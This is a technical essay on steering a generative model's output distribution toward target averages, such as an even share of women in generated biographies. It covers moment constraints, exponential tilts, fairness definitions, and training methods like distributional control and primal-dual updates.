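β is the amount of average reward that justifies one more nat of divergence from the base model. A reward with a fixed β is like a tax on pollution, which sets the price and lets the quantity vary, while a constraint is like a cap, which limits the quantity and lets the price vary. Which is better depends on whether the developer has reason to care about the value of β or the amount of divergence.

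For correctness, a fixed reward may well be a better choice than a fixed target. Raising the strong model in the table from 90% to 98.8% moves it only 0.07 nats from its starting point, while raising the weak one from 10% to 90% moves it 1.76 nats. A fixed target of 90% rules out the first change and requires the second, and there is rarely a reason to want exactly 90% of answers to be right. For the share of women in biographies, the target is the better choice, because the developer knows the number they want and has no independent view on how many nats it is worth.

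Using the target directly requires an estimate of the base model's share, whereas β can go straight into the objective. Dymetman suggests checking a batch of the base model's outputs and calculating β from the result. Moderate errors in the estimate do limited harm. If the true share is 10% and the developer estimates 12%, which could easily happen with 200 samples, a target of 90% produces a share of 88%.

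### Is a fair coin toss better than either result?

Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether it can be sensible to prefer a proportion for its own sake. In expected utility theory, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is the same formula as the average reward, so here too a lottery can never be better than its best possible outcome.

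The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that choosing at random is sometimes better than choosing a fixed outcome. Segal's lecture slides *Randomization and Fairness* give the example of one kidney and two patients, each with a utility of 1 if they receive it and 0 if they don't. Total utility is 1 whoever gets the kidney. If a coin toss decides, each patient has an expected utility of one half, and the total is again 1. A planner who adds up utilities therefore has no reason to toss the coin, yet many people think the planner should, because it gives the second patient what Diamond called a "fair shake".

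Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, identify the principle at stake as State Dominance, which implies that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good results however chance turns out. Tossing a coin for the kidney and simply giving it to the first patient are two such options. If the coin lands heads, the first patient gets the kidney under both. If it lands tails, a different patient gets it under each, but the results are equally good. Anyone who strictly prefers the toss therefore has to reject State Dominance. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the example, showing that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with the independence axiom of expected utility, which requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

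The common reply, which Bradley and Stefánsson associate with the philosopher John Broome, is that the outcomes are badly described. Receiving a kidney through a fair procedure is a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism, just as honest earnings differ from stolen money. Once the descriptions include the procedure, the coin toss leads to better outcomes in both states and can have higher expected utility. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but object that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradiction.

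For a generative model, the redescribed outcome would be a text together with the model's probability of producing it. A score for that pair can favour a proportion, as the penalised score r(x) − β log(π(x)/a(x)) does. So the reply works, but it gives up the convenience of scoring a text without knowing anything about the model that wrote it.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat chances as goods in their own right, with decreasing marginal value. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each of two patients, a fair coin toss has a total value of 1.2, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either patient outright. They accept that equal chances therefore aren't always best. If the value of extra chances declines faster for one patient than for the other, a planner who maximises the total may favour a biased coin.

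Diamond's example involves only one kidney, so the proportion exists only as a probability. A model that writes a million biographies produces an actual collection, and the share of women in it can be counted. Expected utility can be higher for a balanced collection if utility is assigned to the whole collection instead of summed from separate scores. Diamond's difficulty mainly arises when a model makes a single decision, such as which of two equally qualified applicants gets a job.

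### Behaviour that no fixed reward captures

Many reinforcement learning researchers assume that any goal can be expressed as maximising a cumulative numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for Markov rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on what happened earlier. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of whole sequences of actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

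One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. In the simplest case, the actions don't affect which states the agent visits, so the value of a policy is the sum of one reward for each state. The two acceptable policies together use every combination of state and action exactly once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total value, so if the acceptable policies are both optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal too.

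Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They checked each set efficiently with a linear program, which finds a matching reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise.

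These results apply to deterministic policies and concern a different weakness of rewards from the one that matters for proportions. In the grid example, the problem is that the reward doesn't depend on earlier moves. A reward for a whole text or a whole route avoids this problem, because it can give 1 to every route that keeps to one direction. But it still can't require the agent to choose each direction a quarter of the time.

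In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study the second problem. They describe behaviour by how often an agent visits each state-action pair, and set goals that are convex functions of these frequencies. Ordinary reward is the special case in which the function is linear. They prove that for some convex goals no fixed reward has the same solutions. Every fixed reward is maximised by some deterministic policy, but the goal of spreading visits as evenly as possible may have no deterministic solution.

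They address this by letting the reward change. A convex function is the maximum of a family of linear functions, so minimising it becomes a game between two players. In each round, one player chooses a linear function to serve as the reward, and the other uses any standard method to find a good policy for that reward. The average of the policies converges to a solution.

In the biographies example, the quantity to minimise in the game is the squared distance between the share of women and one half. In each round, the reward for a biography of a woman is 1 − 2s, where s is the average share of women over all models so far. The base model has s = 0.074, so the first reward is 0.85 and the best response is a model that writes only about women. This raises the average to 0.537, so the reward turns slightly negative and the next model writes about no women. The average falls to 0.358, then moves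 to 0.519, 0.415 and 0.512, gradually approaching one half.

Every model after the first is extreme, and only the mixture is balanced. To use the mixture, a developer would have to keep all the models and pick one at random for each request. The last reward can't replace the mixture, because at exactly one half that reward is zero for every text, which makes every model optimal. Zahavy and colleagues point out that knowing the best final reward is not, in general, enough to recover the solution.

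The older methods of matching averages fit this scheme. Zahavy and colleagues show that one of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms for imitating an expert is a case of the same game. That algorithm's result may be a random mixture of driving styles. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) uses the same game to meet requirements on several average measurements at once. The opponent keeps changing the weights that combine the measurements into a single reward.

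A KL penalty removes the need for a mixture, because each reward then has a single best response, which is a tilt of the base model instead of an extreme policy. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this for goals that are convex in the distribution of a language model's final answers. The opponent proposes a distribution q over answers, and the best response multiplies the base model's probability of each text by the value of q for the answer it contains, then normalises. With moment constraints, the opponent adjusts the multipliers λ. Once these reach their correct values, the reward λ·φ(x) stops changing, and a model that maximises it under the penalty is the I-projection, so the earlier models are not needed.

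## Which requirements can be written as moment constraints

Multipliers and tilts only help a developer whose requirement can be stated as averages over the model's outputs. Some sensible requirements can't be stated this way, such as "give every user the same answer to this question, whichever answer that is". In most cases, a developer can use two tests to find out whether a requirement can.

### The mixture test and the equal-moments test

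For the mixture test, take two models, p and q, that each meet the requirement. Build a third model that tosses a coin before every output to decide which of the two will write it. If the requirement is a moment constraint, the third model must meet it too. It gives each output x the probability αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x), where α is the coin's chance of picking p, so for any feature φ

E_mix φ = α E_p φ + (1 − α) E_q φ.

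The average on the left is 0.5 if both averages on the right are 0.5, and at least 0.5 if both are at least 0.5.

A requirement passes the equal-moments test for a list of features if it accepts both or rejects both of any two models that have the same average for every feature on the list. A moment constraint must pass because it depends only on these averages. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, point out that with n possible outcomes, the averages of n − 1 yes-or-no features determine the whole distribution. Every requirement therefore passes if the list is long enough, but for texts that list would be far too long to use, so what matters is whether the requirement passes with a short one.

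Passing the mixture test is also nearly sufficient for a requirement to be written as moment constraints. If there are finitely many possible outputs, the models that meet such a requirement form a convex set. If that set is closed, it is an intersection of half-spaces, each defined by a moment constraint of the form E φ ≤ c. The intersection may involve infinitely many half-spaces, which gives three classes of requirement. In the table, 1_F is 1 for biographies of women, 1_D is 1 for biographies of doctors, and q is any distribution over outputs.

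| Requirement | Formula | Linear constraints needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the biographies are about women | E[1_F] = 0.5 | One |
| Half of the texts have at most 200 words | E[1(length ≤ 200)] = 0.5 | One |
| Half of the doctors are women | E[1_D(1_F − 0.5)] = 0 | One |
| Letters praise men and women equally often, and the prompt states the sex | E[praise, given a prompt about a man] = E[praise, given a prompt about a woman] | One |
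| Entropy is at least h | E[−log q(x)] ≥ h for every q | Infinitely many |
| The variance of the length is at least v | E[(length − c)²] ≥ v for every number c | Infinitely many |
| Two independent outputs differ with probability at least d | E[2q(x)] ≤ 1 − d + Σ_x q(x)² for every q | Infinitely many |
| Always answer A or always answer B | E[1_A] = 1 or E[1_B] = 1 | Impossible |
| Entropy is at most h | H(p) ≤ h | Impossible |
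| Sex and profession are independent, with both frequencies free | E[1_F 1_D] = E[1_F] E[1_D] | Impossible |

### Shares, curves and rates

A developer can extend the constraint on length to the whole distribution of lengths by choosing several thresholds and stating what share of the texts should fall below each one. If lengths run from 1 to 1,000 words, 999 such constraints fix the distribution completely.

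A target for a conditional share can also be written as a moment constraint, after some rearranging. The share of women among the doctors is E[1_D 1_F]/E[1_D], and as *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) notes for rates of this kind, a ratio of averages is not linear. But if the developer sets this share equal to a target t, multiplying both sides by E[1_D] and rearranging gives E[1_D(1_F − t)] = 0. The feature being averaged is 1 − t for a woman doctor, −t for any other doctor, and 0 for everyone else.

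A model that never writes about doctors also meets the rewritten constraint, and the I-projection moves partway towards such a model by making biographies of doctors rarer. Suppose 5% of the base model's biographies are about doctors, 10% of those doctors are women, and the target is 50%. Before normalisation, the tilt multiplies the weight of each biography of a woman doctor by 3 and that of each other doctor's biography by 1/3. The total weight of doctors' biographies falls to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.6 of what it was, and after normalisation their share of all biographies falls from 5% to 3.1%. A developer who doesn't want fewer doctors has to add the constraint E[1_D] = 0.05.

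Comparisons between groups are simpler when the model can't influence who belongs to which group. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, study programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, and show that many definitions of fairness are linear constraints on averages within groups. One such definition requires equal selection rates across groups, and another, equalised odds, requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay the loan. Equalised odds also extends to programs that choose among several classes, but *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) needs an equation for every combination of group, predicted class and true class, which makes 200 equations for two groups and ten classes.

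Inequalities between groups can also be written as moment constraints. The four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Agarwal and colleagues quote, requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. This is a linear inequality between two averages for every pair of groups.

Agarwal and colleagues exclude definitions that condition on the program's own decisions. Predictive parity, for example, requires the share of successful applicants who go on to repay to be the same in every group, and the program decides who is successful. If the developer states the rate, say 80%, the step used for the doctors makes the requirement linear within each group. That step doesn't work if the developer requires the rates to be equal without stating what they should be.

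### Floors on diversity

A minimum level of diversity passes the mixture test, because a mixture of two models is at least as diverse as the less diverse of the two. For entropy, the linear constraints come from the identity

E_p[−log q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

For fixed q, the left-hand side is linear in p. It is smallest when q = p, where it equals the entropy of p. The entropy is therefore at least h exactly when the left-hand side is at least h for every q.

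A constraint on entropy can't be replaced by constraints on the averages of a few features. Suppose someone asks two models for a number from one to ten. One model picks five or six with equal probability, and the other picks all ten numbers equally often. Both average 5.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 2.30 nats. Adding the average square to the list would separate these two models, but other pairs would match on both averages and still differ in entropy. Frongillo and Kash prove that with n possible outcomes, computing the entropy takes n − 1 statistics of the kind that linear constraints can identify, which is as many as it takes to describe the distribution completely.

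The probability that two independent outputs match, Σ_x p(x)², also requires n − 1 statistics if each is computed from single outputs. Frongillo and Kash note that one statistic is enough if it is computed from pairs of independent outputs, scoring 1 when they match and 0 when they don't.

Requiring the variance of Y to be at least v is an intermediate case. Variance depends only on E[Y] and E[Y²], so the requirement passes the equal-moments test with two features. But the acceptable pairs of averages satisfy E[Y²] ≥ E[Y]² + v, and that region has a curved edge, so no finite set of linear constraints on the two averages can describe it exactly.

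Infinitely many constraints needn't make the problem hard to solve. The I-projection is still unique, and for an entropy floor it has a simple form. Adding −γH(p) to the divergence and setting the derivative to zero gives

p(x) ∝ a(x)^(1/(1+γ)),

where γ ≥ 0 is the multiplier of the floor. This is the base model at a higher temperature, a setting that flattens its probabilities. For example, if a model gives two answers with probabilities 90% and 10%, its entropy is 0.33 nats. A floor of 0.56 nats makes γ equal to 1, which takes the square root of both probabilities before normalising, and the new shares are 75% and 25%.

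An entropy floor on whole texts is mathematically workable but often the wrong requirement, because flattening the distribution also makes garbled texts more likely. A floor on the variety of topics is safer. If the developer wants ten topics to be exactly equally common, nine ordinary constraints on topic shares are enough.

*Flow Density Control* (2025) similarly classifies objectives for fine-tuning flow and diffusion models, which are often used for images, as linear, convex or general. Each class contains the one before it.

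### Requirements that leave a choice open

Suppose a legal question has two defensible answers, A and B, and a developer wants every user to get the same one. A model that always answers A meets this requirement, as does one that always answers B. But an equal mixture of the two, which picks A or B at random for each user, does not. The requirement therefore fails the mixture test, so no list of moment constraints can express it.

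Consistency passes the equal-moments test because it depends only on the average of one feature, 1_A. But the only acceptable averages are 0 and 1, and mixing a distribution whose average is 0 with one whose average is 1 can produce any average in between.

An upper limit on entropy fails in the same way. A model that always prints the same text has zero entropy, but an even mixture of two such models with different texts has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Upper limits on variance fail because mixing two distributions with the same variance v and different means m and m′, in proportions α and 1 − α, gives a variance of v + α(1 − α)(m − m′)². *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) uses such mixtures to show that variance can't be recovered by minimising an average loss. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) observes that the problem already arises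 for yes-or-no features. For example, distributions with 10% and 90% women both have a variance of 0.09, but their even mixture has 50% women and a variance of 0.25.

Mixing models can break independence even more completely. Suppose one model writes only about women, all of them doctors, and another writes only about men, none of them doctors. Sex and profession are independent within each model because each writes about only one sex, but in a mixture of the two, sex determines whether a person is a doctor.

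If a requirement fixes the value of a single statistic, passing the mixture test is almost enough to make it a moment constraint. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) uses a 2014 theorem by Steinwart and colleagues about statistics that vary continuously with the distribution. Under mild conditions, if the distributions with value r form a convex set for every r, there is a function V(r, x) whose average over x is zero exactly when the statistic equals r. The requirement is then a single moment constraint with V as its feature. For the median, V is 1(x ≤ r) − 0.5.

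Noarov and Roth also discuss solving the problem with variance by treating it together with the mean. If the developer specifies a mean length of 100 words and a variance of 400, the requirement becomes E[Y] = 100 and E[Y²] = 10,400. The same approach works for independence. Once the share of women is fixed at one half, sex and profession are independent exactly when E[1_D(1_F − 0.5)] = 0, which is the constraint on doctors from the table. In both cases the developer has to choose a number that the original requirement left open.

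For consistency, the developer can instead choose the answer by computing the closest model for each alternative and comparing the divergences. If the base model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, a model that always answers A diverges from it by 0.36 nats and one that always answers B by 1.20, so A is the smaller change. If the base model is evenly split, both divergences are 0.69 nats and there is no unique closest model. This method is practical for one question or for many unrelated ones. It takes much more computation when the answers also have to agree with each other, because the number of combinations doubles with every question.

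### What one user sees

When each biography is independently about a woman with probability 0.5, the population share of women is exactly one half, but only about a quarter of sets of ten are evenly split, and about 10.9% have at least eight people of the same sex. If a million users each ask for ten biographies, roughly 109,000 of them will see such a set, and about 2,000 will see only women or only men.

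Researchers often set goals for an agent's expected behaviour, averaged over infinitely many runs, although the agent will be judged on only one run or a few. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) examines this gap for agents that act step by step. The gap doesn't matter for linear goals or constraints, because the average score of the runs equals the score of the average behaviour. These two scores can differ for entropy, KL divergence and the average of the worst outcomes.

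The entropy of a model's distribution over the sexes can differ from the average entropy of the sets of biographies that users see. Suppose a model writes two biographies for a user and the sex of each subject is an independent fair coin toss. The model's distribution has the highest possible entropy, 0.69 nats. But half the time both biographies are about people of the same sex, so the entropy within the pair is zero, and the average over pairs is only 0.35 nats. If the model instead always switched sex for the second biography, every pair would have an entropy of 0.69 nats.

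Mutti and colleagues proved that the loss from optimising the expected behaviour instead of the actual runs is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. In small simulated environments, they compared the best policy for a single run with the best policy for the average over infinitely many runs. One task was to spread six steps as evenly as possible over three states. The policy designed for a single run always achieved an even spread, while the policy designed for the average acted randomly and sometimes left the visits uneven. In another task, the agent had to match an expert who spent a third of the time in one state and two thirds in the other. The single-run policy again matched perfectly, while the other policy sometimes did not.

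The better policies chose each action based on what had already happened in the run. Using this history is generally computationally demanding, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. A chatbot already has part of the history, since earlier outputs in a conversation remain in its input, but it normally has no record of what other users have received.

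A developer who cares about sets of ten can treat each set as one output. "Exactly five of the ten are women" and "all ten answers agree" are then pointwise constraints, so even consistency within a set can be expressed. This only works if the model writes the ten items together, because no choice of distribution can coordinate ten independent draws.

Experiments with random numbers suggest that writing the items in one response helps, though not reliably. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asked 11 language models for samples from a range of statistical distributions, either many in one response or one per request. With many in one response, the best model passed a statistical test for 40% of the distributions, and the median model for 7%. With one per request, ten of the 11 models did not pass for any distribution.

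A list can also be balanced overall while individual positions in it are biased. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models for 1,024 values at a time. For uniform distributions, the lists were sometimes reasonably accurate as a whole, but over many repeated requests, the first and second values did not follow the target distribution. A user who reads only the first item on each list would therefore see biased results.

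### Treating similar people similarly

The share of women who receive a loan and the share of men who receive one can be equal even if the lender treats individuals badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore proposed a requirement on pairs of people: a system should treat two people about as similarly as they are similar for the task at hand. Let d(c, c′) be the distance between persons c and c′, from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who have nothing relevant in common. For a yes-or-no decision, the requirement is

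|P(yes given c) − P(yes given c′)| ≤ d(c, c′) for every pair.

For a generative model, c and c′ are two prompts, such as requests for a reference letter for two different applicants.

Individual fairness passes the mixture test. If two systems each keep the difference below d(c, c′), choosing between them by coin toss does too. Each pair of people adds two linear inequalities, so Dwork and colleagues use linear programming to find the best fair system. The number of inequalities grows quickly, reaching almost a million for 1,000 people.

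Constraints on group averages can't ensure that equally qualified people are treated alike. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. An employer who interviews the 50 qualified men and the 50 unqualified women has interviewed half of each group, but no qualified woman gets an interview. Dwork and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which an organisation deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority to justify later discrimination. They also describe advertisers who show an advert to equal numbers of people in two groups, but choose people who are likely to want the product in one group and people who are very unlikely to want it in the other.

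Individual fairness does not guarantee equal group averages either. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap individual fairness allows between two groups' averages equals the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the average distance people in one group would have to move to match the other group's distribution. In a version of their lending example, 90% of a minority but 10% of the majority have low credit scores. If people with similar scores are at distance 0 and all others are at distance 1, the earthmover distance is 0.8, and a lender can offer its better loan to 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority without treating similar people differently. If the developer also requires equal group averages, the only systems left may be ones that treat everybody nearly alike.

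The constraints then depend on the distances between people, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to these distances one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. A formula based on recorded attributes may not give the right distances. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, whose recorded attributes are very different but who may have a similar risk of stroke.

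When a model writes reference letters for two applicants, the letters contain different names, so whole letters would count as almost completely different even if the model treated both applicants identically. A developer would have to compare features of the letters instead, such as whether they call the applicant brilliant, and require the average of each feature to be close for similar applicants. Two applicants could still score alike on every chosen feature and receive letters of very different quality.

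## Training a model to meet the constraints

The exponential tilt gives the right probability for every complete text, up to the constant Z. A language model needs the probability of each next token (a word or word fragment), given the text so far. Let w(x) = exp(λ·φ(x)) be the weight that the tilt gives to text x. After a beginning b, the tilt's probability for the next token y is

p(y | b) = a(y | b) · V(by) / V(b),

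where V(b) is the average weight of the texts the base model would write if it continued from b. This follows because the tilt's probabilities for all texts that start with b add up to a(b)V(b)/Z.

In the biographies example, a woman's biography has weight 12.5 and any other has weight 1, so before the first token V is 0.074 × 12.5 + 0.926, or 1.85. If 30% of the base model's biographies that open with "Alex" are about women, V after "Alex" is 4.45, and the tilt makes this opening 2.4 times as likely. Sampling exactly from the tilt would require computing V for every possible beginning, and each V is a sum over all continuations. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^188 possible texts of 40 tokens.

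As Khalifa and colleagues point out, the formula for the tilt makes it easy to compare the probabilities of two given texts, but even someone who knew Z couldn't use it to produce samples. Developers therefore train a network that generates text one token at a time to approximate the tilt.

### Fitting the multipliers

The method of Khalifa and colleagues, generation with distributional control, starts with the base model, the features and the target averages. The first stage finds the multipliers. The developer draws N texts from the base model, computes their features, and estimates the averages under a tilt with multipliers λ by reweighting the sample:

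estimated average = Σ_j w(x_j)φ(x_j) / Σ_j w(x_j).

Self-normalised importance sampling estimates the share of biographies about women by giving each such biography a weight of e^λ and every other biography a weight of 1. If 74 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women, the estimated share is 74e^λ/(74e^λ + 926). The developer can adjust λ by gradient steps until the estimate is close to the target, without drawing any new texts.

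Sampling error in this stage carries over into the target. A multiplier fitted on 1,000 base biographies typically gives a true share about 3 percentage points away from 50%, and one fitted on 10,000 gives a share about 1 point away. The stopping rule can introduce a larger error. Khalifa and colleagues stopped when the squared distance between the estimated and required averages fell below 0.01. For a single feature, this allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, so a search that starts from the base model could stop at a share of 40%. Their trained model wrote about women roughly 36% of the time, and part of the shortfall may come from this tolerance rather than from training.

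### Training toward the tilt

The second stage trains a model π to minimise the forward KL divergence KL(p‖π), where p is the tilt. This means raising the average of log π(x) over texts drawn from p. The algorithm can't draw texts from p directly, so it draws them from a proposal model q and uses weights to correct for the difference. In the steps below, P(x) = a(x)w(x) is the tilt before normalisation.

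1. Set both π and q equal to the base model.
2. Draw a text x from q and compute P(x)/q(x).
3. Change the parameters of π in the direction that raises log π(x), by an amount proportional to P(x)/q(x).
4. At intervals, estimate KL(p‖π) and KL(p‖q) from the texts already drawn. If π is closer to the tilt, replace q with a copy of π.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return π.

At first q is the base model, so a biography of a woman counts 12.5 times as much as any other. As q approaches the tilt, P(x)/q(x) approaches Z for every text, and all samples come to count equally. The divergence estimates in step 4 require an estimate of Z, which is the average of P(x)/q(x) under q. Z doesn't change during training, so the algorithm can keep a running average over all batches.

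Updating the proposal matters most for rare features. If every text must contain a word that the base model uses in one text out of 10,000, 9,999 out of 10,000 samples from the base model have weight zero and contribute nothing to training π. Khalifa and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive proposals on three words, which GPT-2 used in roughly one text in 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Over 10,000 updates with three random seeds each, the adaptive versions converged much faster, and their advantage was larger for rarer words. It made little difference whether the algorithm compared the models by KL divergence or by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

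The updates are noisy because every weight is positive or zero. Each update raises the probability of every text with a positive weight, and texts that are already too common become rarer only because others are raised more. Korbak and colleagues noticed that the update has the same form as one in ordinary reinforcement learning, with P(x)/π(x) in place of the reward when the samples come from π itself. The average of this quantity is Z whatever π is, so the algorithm isn't maximising it, but the shared form let them borrow a standard remedy for noise, subtracting a baseline from the reward.

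Subtracting the baseline Z from P(x)/π(x) leaves the average update unchanged. At the start of training in the biographies example, P(x)/π(x) − Z is 10.7 for a biography of a woman and −0.85 for any other, so training now lowers the probability of texts that are too common. Once π equals the tilt, the difference is zero for every text, so individual samples no longer move the parameters in random directions, as they would without the baseline. When the samples come from a separate proposal q, the corrected weight is P(x)/q(x) − Zπ(x)/q(x). In experiments on topic, sentiment and gender, Korbak and colleagues found that the baseline brought models closer to their constraints, reduced the number of samples needed and made training more stable with small batches.

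### Penalising the violation

Smith and colleagues offer two other training objectives. For both, the developer only needs to be able to sample from the model, compute the probability of each sample and differentiate that probability with respect to the model's parameters. The features can come from any program, including another language model that labels the outputs, because training doesn't require differentiating them.

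Their relax loss needs no multipliers. It adds the squared violation of the constraints to a KL penalty:

loss(π) = ‖E_{x∼π} φ(x) − μ‖² + ε KL(π‖a).

Smith and colleagues write the weight ε as λ, but it is a single number the developer chooses, not a multiplier. In each round, the algorithm draws M outputs from the current model, estimates both terms and takes a gradient step.

The squared distance between the batch average and the target overestimates the first term on average, because a batch can miss the target by chance. For a yes-or-no feature with true share s and batches of M outputs, the average excess is s(1 − s)/M, which is smaller when s is close to 0 or 1. Training on this estimate would therefore favour shares that are too close to 0 or 1. Without the KL term, a target of 80% and batches of ten would give a share of 83.3%. Smith and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting the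 within-batch variance divided by M.

The optimum of the relax loss is again an exponential tilt, but with slightly weaker multipliers than the I-projection. Smith and colleagues show that each multiplier equals 2/ε times the remaining shortfall. With no shortfall, the multipliers would be zero and the model would revert to the base, so some violation always remains, as the biographies example shows for a target of 50%.

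| Penalty weight ε | Multiplier at the optimum | Share of women at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 39.5% |
| 0.01 | 2.48 | 48.8% |
| 0.001 | 2.52 | 49.9% |

A small ε looks best in the table but makes training noisier. In a batch of 100 biographies, the share of women has a sampling error of about 5 percentage points. Multiplying this by 2/ε gives an error in the effective multiplier of about 1 when ε is 0.1, but about 100 when ε is 0.001. Developers have to try several values to find a compromise.

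The other objective, the reward loss, uses multipliers estimated from base samples and minimises the reverse divergence KL(π‖p). Khalifa and colleagues target the same tilt with forward KL, so the methods would agree if the network could represent the tilt exactly. Their noise differs because reverse KL uses logarithms of probability ratios, while forward KL uses the ratios themselves. A feature with a multiplier of 7 adds 7 to the logarithm but multiplies the ratio by about 1,100.

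### Rare events and many constraints

Smith and colleagues tested both losses on a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. This base model produced points on a line in two well-separated clusters. Its distribution was known exactly, so they could compute the I-projection and measure how far each trained model was from it. When the clusters were equally common in the base model and the target was 80% of points in the right-hand cluster, models trained with either loss came very close to the I-projection with suitable settings.

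Smith and colleagues then made the right-hand cluster rare and trained the model to halve its probability, using batches of 100 samples. At a base probability of 0.01, both losses removed 80–90% of the error. At 0.001, they removed about 50%, although only about one batch in ten contained any points from the rare cluster. Results were worse at lower probabilities, though Smith and colleagues suspect that larger batches would help. For events with a base probability under 0.1, the relax loss also moved the model further from the base model than necessary.

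Raising a rare event to a fixed share was more successful. With a target of 80%, both losses met the constraint accurately from base probabilities as low as 0.001. This is probably because each increase in the event's probability puts more examples of it in the next batch, whereas examples become scarcer when a model is learning to avoid an event. A developer trying to reduce an already uncommon fault faces the harder case.

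To test many constraints at once, Smith and colleagues used points with k coordinates. Each coordinate was independently positive half the time, and the constraints required each to be positive 80% of the time. The closest compliant distribution, the I-projection, diverges from the original by 0.19 nats per coordinate. With batches of 10,000, the relax loss removed most of the violation even for 1,000 constraints, but the excess divergence over the I-projection grew in proportion to k. The reward loss worked well for fewer than ten constraints. Beyond 30, training with it usually couldn't start, because the target lay outside the convex hull of the feature lists in the sample.

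If every sampled point has fewer than 80% of its coordinates positive, no reweighting of the sample can bring all the averages up to 80%. With 50 coordinates, only about 1.2 base samples in 100,000 have at least 40 positive coordinates, so the experiment's 100,000 samples would contain about one. With 100 coordinates, finding one that reaches 80% would take nearly two billion samples. Reweighting starts to fail earlier, at around 30 coordinates, because the samples have to surround the target in every direction. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 100,000 base samples reweighted to the target with 30 coordinates are equivalent to about ten independent draws from it, but enclosing a point in 30 dimensions takes at least 31 points.

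The relax loss avoids this problem because its samples come from the current model, which moves toward the target gradually. It still did better when Smith and colleagues gave the reward loss the exact multipliers, so poor multipliers can't fully explain the difference. They recommend starting with the reward loss when computing power is limited, since it has no ε to tune and so takes less computation to try. But to use it on one of their real problems, they had to keep only 15 of the 99 constraints they wanted, because they had 2,500 samples from each protein model.

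### Adjusting the multipliers as the model changes

A developer can also update the multipliers during training. In a primal-dual method, the primal step trains the model for the current multipliers, and the dual step measures the averages on new samples and changes each multiplier in proportion to the shortfall:

λ_new = λ + η(μ − current average),

where η is a step size. For an "at least" constraint, the method also keeps the multiplier from falling below zero.

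Suppose η is 4 and training matches the tilted distribution exactly in each round. The base model writes about women 7.4% of the time, which is 0.426 below the 50% target, so the first multiplier is 4 × 0.426, or 1.70. This raises the share to 30.5%. The second multiplier is 2.48, which raises the share to 48.9%, and the third is 2.53, which raises it to 50.0%. Unlike the relax loss, the method adds up all past shortfalls, so the multiplier can stay at 2.53 once the current shortfall is zero. It also measures the averages on the current model, so samples from the base model don't have to cover the target distribution.

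Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025), in *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, apply this approach to diffusion models. (Shervin Khalafi is not the Muhammad Khalifa of the text method.) According to Smith and colleagues, their tests involved at most four constraints.

The main drawback is repeated training. Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026) explain in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* that training to convergence after every change of multiplier takes a lot of computation, while stopping early leaves a network that blends the targets of several earlier rounds. The finished model also can't adapt if the developer later changes the required averages.

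An alternative is to train one network that takes the multipliers as an extra input, so that it can sample from a whole family of tilts. The sampler then searches for the right multipliers during generation. At each step, it removes some noise from a group of samples using the current multipliers, predicts the finished samples, computes their average features and adjusts the multipliers. All samples in the group share multipliers, so the constraints apply to their average and not to each sample.

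One application is dividing transmission power among wireless users who interfere with one another. There may be no single allocation that gives every user the required data rate, but alternating between several can do so on average. On this task, training with repeated updates of the multipliers became competitive with the new method only after an extra stage of training with the final multipliers held fixed, and it needed more than ten times as many rounds. The targets come from a known formula and start from a uniform distribution, so the experiments don't show how well the method would preserve a large pretrained model.

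### Supervised training and steering tokens

For a single yes-or-no feature, a developer may not need multipliers. Suppose the base model writes 1,000 biographies, 74 of them about women, and the target is half. The developer keeps those 74 and a random 74 of the others, which gives a sample from the I-projection. Ordinary supervised training on this sample raises the average log-probability of its texts, so it minimises forward KL to the same target as the method of Khalifa and colleagues, up to sampling error. A model that fits the target distribution, rather than memorising the sample, will also have the target averages.

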